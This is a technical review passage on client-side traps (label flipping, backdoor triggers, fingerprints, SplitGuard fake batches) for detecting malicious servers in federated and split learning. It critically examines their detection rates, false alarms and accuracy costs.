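Erdoğan and colleagues expected SplitGuard to work against future hijacking attacks too. They argued that an attack could evade it only by learning much about the agreed task, which would probably make the attack less effective, or by using a different loss for each label, which clients could prevent by keeping their labels private.

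Later attacks combined hijacking with the agreed task. Liu and colleagues describe an attack called SIA, in which the server trains a model for the agreed task alongside the hijacking, both to disguise the attack and to help the client's layers retain useful detail. Including the agreed task doesn't always prevent detection, since SplitGuard caught a server that simply averaged the two losses. But an adaptive server later defeated SplitGuard by recognising the fake batches and responding to them as an honest server would.

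*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) identifies this risk as one of SplitGuard's two weaknesses, along with the number of settings the client has to choose, including α, β and the threshold. It proposes checking the gradients for outliers instead of planting traps. It also notes that the known attacks all start at the beginning of training, and that existing detectors may work less well against one that starts later. SplitGuard's running sums would add to this problem, because they would still include gradients from the honest period, which could keep the score high after the attack began.

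A larger problem is that a server can recover private data without hijacking the client's training. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek themselves showed in *UnSplit* (2022) that a server that follows the protocol and knows only the structure of the client's layers can reconstruct the client's inputs from the outputs it receives. SplitGuard would correctly give that server a high score, because the server is training the agreed task.

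Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, see a general shift toward attacks that are harder to detect. Early attacks such as feature-space hijacking disrupted training and were easy to detect, while newer ones, such as PCAT and FORA, train a substitute for the client's layers and barely disturb training. A client can't rely on the server's gradients to detect these newer attacks, so to protect itself it has to limit what its outputs reveal, for example by keeping more layers or adding noise.

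Liu and colleagues still present SplitGuard as a representative detector in 2026, but they don't mark it as designed for or tested on large language models. A pretrained language model already predicts many words correctly, so wrong labels might change its gradients from the start, without the client having to wait for the model to learn. However, SplitGuard's published results cover only image classifiers.

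## When do traps miss an attack or raise a false alarm?

Every trap in federated learning depends on averaging, which SplitGuard does not use. A trap works only if an attack gives the client a much larger share of the returned model than honest averaging would. This difference is largest in the single-target attack and shrinks if the orchestrator targets a group or favours a client only partly.

### How much the client's share changes

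When *N* clients hold equal amounts of data, each has a share of 1/*N* in an honest average. If the orchestrator averages only *n* targets, each target's share rises to 1/*n*. The table shows these shares for the federations that El Mestari and colleagues simulated.

| Clients | Targets | Honest share | Share under attack | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.80 |
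| 7 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.23 |

A fingerprint measures the share directly. With a target strength of 1 and noise of 0.06, as in the earlier example, the attacked and honest readings differ by 13 standard deviations in the five-client test but only three in the seven-client test. The published rule sets the threshold at a multiple of the honest reading. With a multiple of 2, the client in the group of three reads 0.33 against a threshold of 0.29, so a little noise can hide the attack. With a multiple of 2.5, the threshold is above the reading, so the client will usually miss the attack.

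Label flipping has a tipping point instead. Suppose the client's model scores the planted label *a* points above the true one, while the other models score it *b* points below. If the client's share is *s*, the averaged model gives the planted label when

$$s > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In the earlier example, *a* was 2 and *b* was 3, so the tipping point is 0.6. A single target has a share of 1 and gets its planted labels back. A target in a group of three has a share of 0.33, so the manipulated model corrects the labels as an honest one would, and the client misses the attack. If the other clients are less sure of the true label and *b* is 0.5, the tipping point falls to 0.2. The trap then works, because 0.2 is between the honest share of 0.14 and the attacked share of 0.33. If *b* is 0.2, the tipping point is 0.09, and the client gets its planted labels back even after honest averaging, which raises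 a false alarm.

The trap's usefulness against a group attack therefore depends on how well the other clients have learned the class, which the client can't see.

### Partial favouritism

The orchestrator can also mix the honest average with the client's own model. If the client's model gets a weight of λ in the mixture, the client's total share is

$$s = \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{N}$$

With 20 clients and λ = 0.79, a client's own update makes up 0.8 of the manipulated model. Suppose the client has flipped six labels and its own model has learned them all, but scores one of them only 0.5 points above the true label. If the other models score the true label for that image 3 points higher than the flipped one, the mixture predicts the true label, because 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2. The Poison Effectiveness Score (PES), which is close to zero when the planted labels survive, then rises to 1/6.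 The client misses the attack because this score is above 0.01, the threshold that caught every single-target attack.

A fingerprint is much harder to evade this way. The client would measure 0.8, eight times the threshold of 0.1. The orchestrator would have to keep the client's share below about 0.1, twice its fair value, to avoid an alarm.

The harm probably weakens along with the signal, but El Mestari and colleagues give no separate membership-inference figures for group targets and didn't test mixtures. The closest evidence concerns a different observer, one who sees only the average of *N* clients' updates. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data and training, the upper limit on what this observer can learn about one client falls in proportion to 1/*N* when each client sends a gradient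 from a single batch. Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2 to 50 clients show about the same decline for FedAvg.

By that rule, an average of three clients reveals roughly 7/3 as much about each client as an average of seven. This ratio applies to what another target in the group could learn, but not to what the orchestrator learns, because the orchestrator sees each update separately.

The measured leakage also grew linearly with the number of rounds. If memorisation builds up similarly, a mild attack over many rounds could do as much harm as a strong one over a few, and a test that checks each round separately might never detect it.

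The client can reduce noise by averaging its readings over several rounds. Suppose the orchestrator doubles the client's share from 0.05 to 0.10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, the client can't detect this from one fingerprint reading. But if the client uses a new fingerprint each round and the noise is independent, the average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.012, and the two shares are about four standard deviations apart. However, the client stays exposed to the attack for those 25 rounds.

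### Results with a group of targets

The table gives the best accuracy and F1 score that El Mestari and colleagues report for label flipping and the trigger in the seven-client group attack. These two scores sometimes come from different thresholds. The last column gives a reconstructed false-alarm rate for label flipping at the threshold with the best F1 score, assuming about as many honest rounds as attacked ones.

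| Dataset | Label flip accuracy | Label flip F1 | Trigger accuracy | Trigger F1 | Honest rounds flagged by label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.611 | 0.720 | 0.550 | 0.667 | 7 of 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.520 | 0.658 | 2 of 24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.655 | 0.737 | 0.583 | 0.659 | 19 of 29 |
| PATHMNIST | 0.697 | 0.762 | 0.543 | 0.625 | 10 of 17 |
| EUROSAT | 0.711 | 0.776 | 0.600 | 0.704 | 11 of 19 |

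Label flipping works well only on CIFAR-10, where, judging by the figures, it misses one attack and raises two false alarms in 48 rounds. On the other four datasets, it catches almost every attack but also flags more than half of the rounds without one.

The trigger does little better than chance. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a test with no information gets its best expected F1 score by flagging everything. If a fraction *b* of the rounds are attacked, that score is

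$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

On every dataset except EUROSAT, the trigger got its best F1 score with a threshold of 0.01, at which the client raises an alarm if just over 1% of its stamped samples get the target label. This is close to flagging everything, which gives an F1 score of 0.667 in a balanced test. The trigger's best scores range from 0.625 to 0.704.

Even the EUROSAT result is weak. The figures imply that the test flagged 19 of 20 attacked rounds and 15 of 20 honest ones, so it classified 24 of 40 correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well 13% of the time, and El Mestari and colleagues could also choose among several thresholds.

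Fingerprinting detected the group attack only on MNIST, and not until round 8. Label flipping raised its first alarm in round 1 on every dataset except PATHMNIST, where it took until round 10. The trigger took two to six rounds to raise one. But an early alarm is weak evidence of an attack if the test also flags honest rounds often.

El Mestari and colleagues conclude that label flipping and the trigger both "maintain effectiveness" when the orchestrator targets several clients. In one appendix they write that the trigger outperforms label flipping in this case, but this is probably a slip. The results in their table contradict it on all five datasets, and in another appendix they describe label flipping as far better.

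One suggestion is that clients who can communicate should agree on a shared class to mislabel, or a shared trigger. But the clients don't know who the targets are, so they would all have to plant the same signal, which would then also remain after honest averaging. Planting more samples or using a stronger fingerprint avoids this coordination problem, but has its own drawbacks for the shared model. A stronger fingerprint would help against noise, since a target strength of 10 would raise the difference between readings from 0.19 to 1.9. The ratio between the readings would still be 2.3, so the client would still need a threshold below 2.3 times the honest reading.

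### Differences in data and larger federations

Skewed data makes a client's model overfit more, which strengthens a trap's evidence of an attack, but it also makes the clients' models drift apart during local training, which adds noise. El Mestari and colleagues measured the combined effect in their 20-client MNIST experiment at Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

As the data became more alike, label flipping's F1 score improved against a single target but fell slightly against two. The paper's explanation is that targets with similar data partly correct each other's planted labels. The trigger's single-target score also fell as the data became more alike. Against two targets with the most skewed data, the trigger's score fell to 0.20, far below what flagging everything would score in a balanced test.

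The fingerprint scores are harder to explain:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target, F1 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Two targets, F1 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Fingerprinting detects an attack on two of 20 clients but fails to detect one on three of seven. Dilution could explain the difference, because a target's share rises tenfold in the first case and only 2.3-fold in the second. But it doesn't explain why fingerprinting detects an attack on a single client much less well than an attack on two, since a single target's share rises twentyfold, which should make the attack even easier to detect.

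El Mestari and colleagues attribute these results to poor threshold calibration at this number of clients. But the best threshold at α = 0.5 and α = 1.0 was 0.50 for both attacks, and the reading for a single target should be about twice as high as for each of two targets. Different fingerprint strengths may explain the results, or the paper may contain an error.

The apparent benefit of similar data for the group attack is also doubtful. At α = 0.1, the best threshold was −1.00, the lowest value a cosine can take, so a client using that threshold would flag practically every round. The score of 0.66 is about what flagging every round would give in a balanced test. The improvement to 0.95 may therefore show only that a useful threshold existed for the less skewed data. On EUROSAT, the best fingerprint threshold was −1.00 in all six combinations of skew and attack.

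El Mestari and colleagues tested label flipping and fingerprinting with up to 50 clients, under both FedAvg and FedOpt, and again report the results only as plots. As the number of clients grew, the label-flip scores of targets and other clients became closer, and false alarms increased under the group attack. Fingerprinting usually still distinguished targets from other clients, but it became more sensitive to the choice of strength, especially with FedOpt.

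The ratios in the first table predict the opposite, since more clients should dilute the honest signal further. One possible reason is that each client has less data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, or 1,200 per client when 50 clients share them equally. A client with non-IID data may have only a few images in its rarest class, which makes its PES very coarse.

The setup may also have distorted the false-alarm rate. With 20 clients, the paper lists clients 0 and 1 as attack targets and clients 1 and 2 as the ones used to measure false alarms. With 50 clients, the targets are clients 0 to 3, and the clients used to measure false alarms are 2 to 5. If these lists are correct, half of the clients used to measure false alarms were also under attack. The lists may contain numbering mistakes, but the published code should show which clients were used.

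### Honest alarms from unusual data

Label flipping works only if other clients correct the planted labels. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, no other client can correct its planted labels for that disease. Suppose the hospital's model scores the planted label 2 points above the correct one, and the other four models, which were not trained on the disease, score the two labels equally. The average margin is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = +0.4, so an unmanipulated global model still predicts the planted label and the hospital raises a false alarm.

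The problem could be worse if the other clients have many examples of the class that the hospital uses as its false label, because their training favours that class in general and may strengthen the planted answer.

El Mestari and colleagues acknowledge that a client with unique data may see its own influence persist. They argue that such a client can still recognise an attack, because an attack causes a "rapid spike" in the score while natural convergence doesn't. They present no experiment to test this, and in the same paragraph they write that honest scores can also "temporarily spike".

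An honest score can change from one round to the next. Suppose a second hospital also treats the disease, and its model scores the true label 3 points above the planted one. With five clients, the average margin is (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2, and the returned model corrects the planted labels. If the second hospital misses the next round, the average is 2/4 = +0.5, and the returned model keeps all the planted labels. The PES suddenly drops to zero, just as it does in a single-target attack.

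An attack can also occur without a sudden change in the score. If the attack begins in round 1, the score is suspicious from the start. An orchestrator that starts honestly can avoid a sudden change by raising the client's share gradually.

A fingerprint's inner product doesn't depend on whether other clients hold similar data, as long as the fingerprint is random and the client's share is constant. But its cosine can rise as training converges, because the cosine divides the inner product by the length of the averaged change, which shrinks. In the earlier 20-client example, the cosine under an honest orchestrator is 0.00024 when that length is 2 and 0.0024 when it is 0.2. The second value exceeds the threshold of 0.0015 and raises a false alarm. The client can avoid this by recalculating the expected cosine each round.

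El Mestari and colleagues propose that clients divide each score by how much it has varied in recent rounds. This should help with ordinary fluctuations, but the score can vary very little under a constant attack. In a single-target attack under plain averaging, the PES is always exactly zero, so its variance is also zero.

A client using label flipping can reduce the risk by planting its labels in a class that other clients probably hold, even if that class isn't its own rarest. One sign that others hold a class is that the model the client receives at the start of a round, before it trains on planted labels, already recognises the class well. This sign is most informative the first time the client takes part, because in later rounds the model may recognise the class as a result of the client's own updates.

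### Choosing a threshold without knowing the answer

The best thresholds in the seven-client and five-client tests ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. For label flipping, 0.01 was best against a single target on every dataset, but the best values against a group were between 0.1 and 0.95. A client doesn't know which attack it might face, so it can't tell which threshold to use. A high threshold can also cause false alarms. In the earlier example with six flipped images, the honest round had a PES of 0.83, so a client using a threshold of 0.9 would wrongly flag it as an attack.

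El Mestari and colleagues chose thresholds on the test data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls this biased parameter selection and warns that it easily produces over-optimistic results. Choosing the threshold on one set of runs and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this problem. Researchers could use the published code to pick a threshold on four datasets and test it on the fifth.

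A client could also record scores before joining, by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients and running honest rounds with its own trap. These reference rounds are certain to be honest, but the real clients' data may differ from the simulated clients' data. The client should therefore try several degrees of skew in how it divides the dataset and use the threshold from the most difficult case.

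### Testing in every round

Even a small false-alarm rate adds up when a client tests repeatedly. If each honest round has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one in *T* rounds is

$$1 - 0.95^T$$

The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten rounds and 99.4% over 100. A client that leaves at the first alarm would almost certainly leave an honest federation before the end of a 100-round training run.

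To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 rounds at 5%, the client needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per round, or one in 2,000 honest rounds. A few dozen past scores are too few to set a threshold for that rate. With a fingerprint, the client can instead set the threshold by calculating the tail of the noise distribution.

A client can also wait for three alarms in a row before leaving. If rounds are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of three false alarms in a row within 100 honest rounds is about 1.2%. If the orchestrator attacks every round and the trap reliably detects it, waiting delays the client's exit by only two rounds. But an orchestrator that attacks two rounds out of every three would evade this rule.

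### Rare attacks

The experiments used roughly equal numbers of attacked and honest rounds. Nobody knows how common such attacks are in practice, but if they are rare, most alarms will be false. The share of alarms that are real depends on the fraction of rounds attacked (*p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*):

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

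If 1% of 10,000 rounds are attacked, a test that catches every attack but has a 5% false-alarm rate flags all 100 attacked rounds and 495 of the 9,900 unattacked ones. Only 100 of its 595 alarms, or about 17%, are real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer intrusions. He considered a site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the system detected every intrusion, it could flag only around one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do, and that staff would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

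*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns that precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can mislead when attacks are more common in the test data than in reality. This can happen in balanced tests, where half the rounds are attacked. In such a test on EUROSAT, label flipping had a precision of about 63% against the group attack. If only 1% of rounds were attacked and its error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

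Repeated testing makes a single alarm even less informative. Suppose 1% of orchestrators are dishonest and a client tests for 100 rounds with perfect detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Nearly every client will see at least one alarm even if the orchestrator is honest, so seeing one leaves the probability of a dishonest orchestrator at about 1%. Three alarms in a row somewhere in the 100 rounds would raise it to a little under one half, if false alarms were independent.

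False alarms aren't independent for a client with unusual data, because whatever caused the first is likely to cause the next two. After an alarm, a client using label flipping should plant its next labels in a different class, preferably one that other clients hold. It could also switch to a fingerprint, whose inner product doesn't depend on other clients correcting a wrong label.

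## What do traps cost the shared model?

If attacks are rare, most clients that set traps have an honest orchestrator, so their traps only affect training. Label flipping and triggers teach the model something false, and a fingerprint pushes its weights in a random direction. Averaging passes part of these changes on to every other client. El Mestari and colleagues derive upper limits on the damage from label flipping and fingerprints, and measure the shared model's accuracy when one or ten of 20 clients set traps.

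### A limit for label flipping

The derivation follows the wrong labels from one client to the whole federation:

1. A client flips labels only in its rarest class, which holds at most 1/*K* of its data when there are *K* classes. With a flip ratio of $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$, at most $\alpha_{\text{flip}}/K$ of its labels are therefore wrong.
2. If the trap-setting clients together hold a share $f_{\text{det}}$ of all the data, wrong labels make up at most $f_{\text{det}}\,\alpha_{\text{flip}}/K$ of the total.
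3. The loss of accuracy is at most a constant *C* times that share, plus a term for the drift between clients' models during local training.

$$\Delta_{\text{Acc}} \le C\,\frac{f_{\text{det}}\,\alpha_{\text{flip}}}{K} + O(\eta^2 E^2 \Delta_{\text{grad}})$$

In the drift term, η is the learning rate, *E* is the amount of local training, and $\Delta_{\text{grad}}$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ from the overall gradient.

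PATHMNIST has nine classes. With 20 equal clients, the first term is:

| Trap-setting clients | Flip ratio 0.1 | Flip ratio 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056% × *C* | 0.194% × *C* |
| 10 | 0.556% × *C* | 1.94% × *C* |
| 20 | 1.11% × *C* | 3.89% × *C* |

El Mestari and colleagues don't estimate *C*, because it depends on the loss function and the complexity of the model. They write *C* = O(1), which means only that it doesn't grow with the other quantities. If *C* is 1, ten clients with a flip ratio of 0.35 reduce the model's performance by up to 1.94 percentage points. If *C* is 5, they reduce it by up to 9.7 points. Doubling the flip ratio doubles the first term, so a client can use the formula to compare settings, but without a value for *C* it can't conclude that a particular setting is safe.

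The drift term is no easier to use. Clients generally can't observe $\Delta_{\text{grad}}$, and the paper defines *E* in one place as the number of gradient steps and in another as the number of passes over the data. A client with 1,000 images in batches of 50 takes 80 steps in four passes. The term grows with the square of *E*, so the two definitions give results that differ by a factor of 400 for this client. Clients also drift apart without traps, so much of this term comes from training on non-IID data.

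### Measured accuracy

El Mestari and colleagues trained 20 clients with FedAvg and an honest orchestrator, and compared the shared model's test accuracy with a baseline in which nobody set a trap. They tried two strengths of each trap. With one trap-setting client, the curves on MNIST and PATHMNIST were indistinguishable from the baseline. With ten, the results were:

| Trap | MNIST | PATHMNIST | EUROSAT |
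|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | No visible loss | No visible loss at a ratio of 0.1, lasting gap of about 2% at 0.35 | Temporary dips at 0.35 |
| Backdoor trigger | No visible loss | No visible loss | Small lasting gap at the stronger setting |
| Fingerprint | No visible loss | Small temporary dip at the weaker setting | Temporary dips at the stronger setting |

On EUROSAT, all methods were near the baseline in later rounds. El Mestari and colleagues attribute the dips mainly to increased client drift and the difficulty of the dataset.

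They also consider the 2% gap on PATHMNIST consistent with the limit of 1.94% × *C*. But that limit assumes the rarest class makes up a ninth of each client's data, which is only possible if all nine classes are equally common. Non-IID clients usually hold far less of their rarest class. If it made up 2% of their data, only 0.35% of all labels would be wrong, and the same gap would imply a *C* of about 6. The measurement therefore doesn't confirm that *C* is close to 1.

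These accuracy measurements all come from federations of 20 clients, while the clearest detection results come from federations of five. One trap-setting client among five holds a fifth of the data, as much as four clients among 20. With a flip ratio of 0.35 and nine classes, its limit is 0.78% × *C*, four times the limit for one client among 20.

### Fingerprints and triggers

For fingerprints, El Mestari and colleagues limit the rise in the model's loss, because accuracy is harder to analyse. They take each fingerprint to be a random vector of length 1, multiplied by a strength $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$. Such vectors barely overlap in a large model, so their squared lengths add up in the average. For equal clients, the squared length of the combined disturbance is about

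$$\|\delta\|^2 \approx \alpha_{\text{fp}}^2\,\frac{f_{\text{det}}}{N}$$

Suppose ten of 20 clients add fingerprints. Averaging reduces each fingerprint to 1/20 of its length, or 1/400 of its squared length, so the ten together add up to 10/400, or 1/40, of one original fingerprint's squared length. With ten of 40 clients, the total is 10/1,600, or 1/160. The limit shrinks even if half of the clients set traps, because 20 of 40 give 20/1,600, or 1/80.

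At the two strengths in the experiment, 0.000091 and 0.0091, the limits for ten of 20 clients are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, times a constant. El Mestari and colleagues conclude that the disturbance is negligible, but there are three reasons for caution:

- *The limit holds only on average.* A smooth loss can also change in proportion to the length of the disturbance. This part averages out to zero for random fingerprints, but a particular fingerprint may be unlucky.
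- *The fingerprint may be longer than the limit assumes.* With entries of +1 or −1 at 11,000 positions, as in the earlier example, the squared length is 11,000 times as large. The limit at the higher strength is then about 0.02, which is no longer obviously negligible.
- *The limit covers one round.* If clients reuse their fingerprints for 100 rounds and training doesn't remove them, the disturbance becomes 100 times as long and the limit 10,000 times as high. With new fingerprints each round, the limit is only 100 times as high.

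A client could avoid most of the build-up by reversing the sign of its fingerprint every other round. If the server averages honestly and the clients' shares of the average stay constant, each reversed fingerprint would cancel the previous one.

The measurements are more reassuring than the formula. On PATHMNIST, El Mestari and colleagues report a dip with the weaker fingerprint but none with one 100 times as strong. This suggests that chance variation or drift caused the dip, rather than the fingerprint.

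They found no comparable limit for triggers, because the share of stamped images doesn't determine the harm. A large network may learn the patch almost separately from its ordinary task, so even many stamped images may leave clean accuracy unchanged. But if the trigger is a white rectangle and some ordinary satellite pictures have snow or cloud in the same corner, the model may give those pictures the trigger's label too. A limit would require assumptions about the model's capacity, its training and how closely the trigger resembles real features.

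### What average accuracy hides

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) measured how flipped labels affect a single class. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 clients, and the malicious ones relabelled all their pictures of dogs as cats. When 40% of the clients were malicious, the model's recall for dogs (the share of dog pictures it recognised) fell from about 69% to zero. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

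Dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures, so misclassifying all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about seven points, but it fell by only four. The other classes must have gained accuracy, probably because a model that answers "cat" more often also recognises more of the real cats. Jebreel and colleagues note that label flipping is hard to detect because it doesn't affect the other classes.

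Honest trap-setters flip a smaller share of their labels and often choose different classes. The danger is greatest for a class that is rare everywhere. Suppose 20 hospitals have equal numbers of images, and the same disease is the rarest class at each, making up 1% of its images. If ten of the hospitals flip 35% of their labels for this disease, 17.5% of its images across the federation would be mislabelled. They would all get the same wrong label, because the published method always replaces the true class with the next one in the numbering. Even if the model stopped recognising the disease, its overall accuracy would fall by no more than one percentage point.

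In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, recall for dogs fell by 7.9 points when a tenth of the clients were malicious and by 25.4 points when a fifth were. The hospitals would probably do less damage than this, because each also trains on the 65% of images it labels correctly. But El Mestari and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so their results can't rule out this kind of harm. A hospital could check for it by keeping some correctly labelled images of the disease out of training and measuring each returned model's recall on them. However, the hospital may have few images to spare if the disease is rare.

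Measuring average accuracy also can't detect a leftover trigger, because the test images don't contain the patch. El Mestari and colleagues report two sets of results, one of which implies that honest averaging among five clients often left the trigger almost intact. If a hospital deployed such a model, anyone who knew the pattern could use this backdoor to force the chosen answer. El Mestari and colleagues don't propose removing triggers at the end of training.

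### Discarding the damage or letting it fade

In split learning, a SplitGuard client avoids part of the damage by not updating its own layers after a fake batch. An honest server processes the fake batch like any other, so its layers still learn from the random labels.

Erdoğan and colleagues measured the remaining harm in a model in which the client trained only one layer, so almost the whole network was exposed to the fake batches. About one batch in ten was fake. The table shows test accuracy after three epochs, averaged over ten runs.

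| Dataset | No random labels | All labels in fake batches random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.68% | 98.92% | +0.24 |
| FashionMNIST | 89.60% | 89.44% | −0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.24% | 63.28% | −0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.5% | 35.86% | −0.64 |

When the client randomised only some of the labels in each fake batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.7 points below the original to 2.1 points above it, with no consistent trend. The experiment rules out a large loss, but a loss of about one point could easily go undetected.

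With ten classes, about 9% of the labels the server received were wrong, compared with at most 1.94% in the label-flip experiment on PATHMNIST. Random labels may do less harm per image because they push the model towards many different classes and their effects partly cancel out, while flipped labels always push it towards the same one. Three epochs may also be too few for the network to memorise random labels, so longer training could do more damage.

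A client in federated learning can't discard its trap this way, because the signal has to be in the update it sends. Qin and colleagues instead rely on later training to erase their boosted triggers. They report that planting a trigger temporarily disturbs accuracy, and that each client's final training on clean data restores it for IID and non-IID clients.

Qin and colleagues report these accuracies only in a plot, and the comparison doesn't separate the harm done by the triggers from the benefit of the extra training. A fairer baseline would give the FedAvg model the same final training. The clients also keep their cleaned models to themselves, so anyone who uses the last shared model without cleaning it may still get the most recent trigger.

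Forgetting may also help clients that use label flipping. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model can still reach good accuracy if malicious clients stop flipping labels early in training. An honest client could therefore run its tests in the early rounds and then train only on correct labels, but it would miss an attack that began later.

### Computing time

El Mestari and colleagues say label flipping takes a lot of computation because the client measures accuracy on the flipped samples twice per round. They don't give times in seconds, but the measurement should take little computation. A client with 1,000 images and six flipped labels runs the model on only 12 extra images, while four passes of training process 4,000. Training probably adds more computation, because the model needs four or more passes to learn the flipped labels. In a federation that would otherwise use one pass per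 round, the client would have to do at least four times as much training.

Qin and colleagues needed 0.93 seconds to plant their trigger in ResNet-18 and 0.10 seconds to check it on a single graphics card. For two smaller networks, planting and checking together took 0.39 and 0.67 seconds. These times don't include the clean training at the end. Only one client per round has to plant and check the trigger, and its update is no larger than usual.

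SplitGuard lengthened an epoch on CIFAR-10 by 22%, and each of the three gradient sums that the client stores took up only 2.3 kilobytes.

### Comparison with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result, usually by capping each contribution and adding random noise. The noise reduces accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. El Mestari and colleagues argue that traps reduce accuracy less, because they do so only in rounds when a client uses them.

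This advantage largely disappears if the client tests in every round as a precaution, because testing can then reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. El Mestari and colleagues measured all their accuracy losses under an honest orchestrator. Testing in one round out of ten would cut the average number of flipped labels by 90%, but an attack could run for nine rounds before the next test.

If the client adds differential privacy noise before sending its update, the noise limits what the orchestrator can learn even by passive observation, while a trap only warns the client of manipulation. El Mestari and colleagues didn't measure how much differential privacy reduces accuracy, so we can't tell from their results which method reduces it less.

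In split learning, differential privacy alone may not stop a hijacking server from reconstructing a client's data. Erdoğan and colleagues describe an experiment by Gawron and Stubbings in which a client applied differential privacy to the gradients it received from such a server. The noise slowed the attack, but the server still reconstructed the data accurately after more training. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest combining the noise with SplitGuard, so that the client has more time to detect the attack before the server learns much.

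### When a trap is harmless

For image classifiers trained with FedAvg by about 20 clients, the evidence supports calling these traps harmless to average accuracy:

- Label flipping at a ratio of 0.1, even if half the clients use it. At 0.35, the evidence supports this only for a single client.
- Fingerprints at the strengths tested, if the clients can tolerate temporary dips.
- Triggers at the weaker setting, although clients should also check that the final model no longer responds to them.

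For label flipping, the class should also be common enough elsewhere in the federation that the other clients' correct labels outweigh the planted ones. El Mestari and colleagues don't report the accuracy loss for federations of five or for FedOpt, so a client in either case would have to measure it, for example by simulating the federation on public data with and without the trap.

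## What happens when the server notices the trap?

A trap resembles an attack, and many servers look for attacks. Raj and colleagues say that detecting and excluding malicious participants is vital to a reliable federated model. An honest server that notices a trap may therefore discard the client's update. A dishonest server may keep the update and behave well while the client is testing.

### An honest server that rejects the update

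El Mestari and colleagues describe label flipping and triggers as controlled poisoning, and warn that an honest but "rigid" server may flag or exclude the client. By rigid they mean a server that uses robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates. They name two such rules:

- *Trimmed mean* treats each weight separately. The server sorts the clients' values, discards the *k* largest and *k* smallest, and averages the rest. If five clients send 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 and *k* is 1, the result is 0.55, and the client that sent 0.90 has no influence on that weight.
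- *Krum* compares whole updates. The server adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. A variant, Multi-Krum, keeps several updates and averages them.

Krum can cause a false alarm even when it accepts the trap. When the server keeps only the trap-setter's update, it returns that client's own model, so the trap gives the same reading as in a single-target attack, although the server has followed its rule and sent everyone the same model. If Krum picked each of 20 clients equally often, this would happen about once every 20 rounds.

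Whether a server notices a fingerprint depends on how strong the fingerprint is. In the earlier example, the client added a fingerprint of length 0.0095 to an update of length 2, which made the update about 0.001% longer. That is far too little for a distance-based rule to detect. A boosted trigger like Qin and colleagues' would stand out much more if secure aggregation didn't hide it.

In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai ran the experiment closest to a client setting an ordinary trigger. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One of the ten planted a small pixel pattern for 250 consecutive rounds. The table shows how often three defences excluded that client when the data was highly skewed (Dirichlet α = 0.2).

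| Learning rate of the client with the trigger | Multi-Krum | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 0.025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 99% |
| 0.04 | 8% | 39% | 96% |
| 0.055 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| *Honest clients wrongly excluded* | 34–44% | 34–44% | 15–21% |

FLAME groups similar updates, drops those that stand out and adds noise to the rest. BackdoorIndicator is a kind of trap set by the server. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it on a few hundred unrelated images with arbitrary labels. Ordinary local training soon erases what the model learned from them, but training on a backdoor tends to preserve it, so the server excludes clients whose models still give those images the arbitrary labels.

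The honest clients trained at a learning rate of 0.05, and a trap-setter would normally do the same. That value falls between the last two learning rates in the table, and Multi-Krum's detection rate jumps from 8% to 100% between them, so the trap-setter's chance of exclusion is hard to predict. With less skewed data (α = 0.9), Multi-Krum caught only 24% of the trigger updates at a learning rate of 0.055, and FLAME caught 54%. BackdoorIndicator caught at least 87% in every setting in this comparison, so a trigger is a poor choice of trap in a federation that uses BackdoorIndicator. Li and Dai didn't test fingerprints or an honest client's flipped labels.

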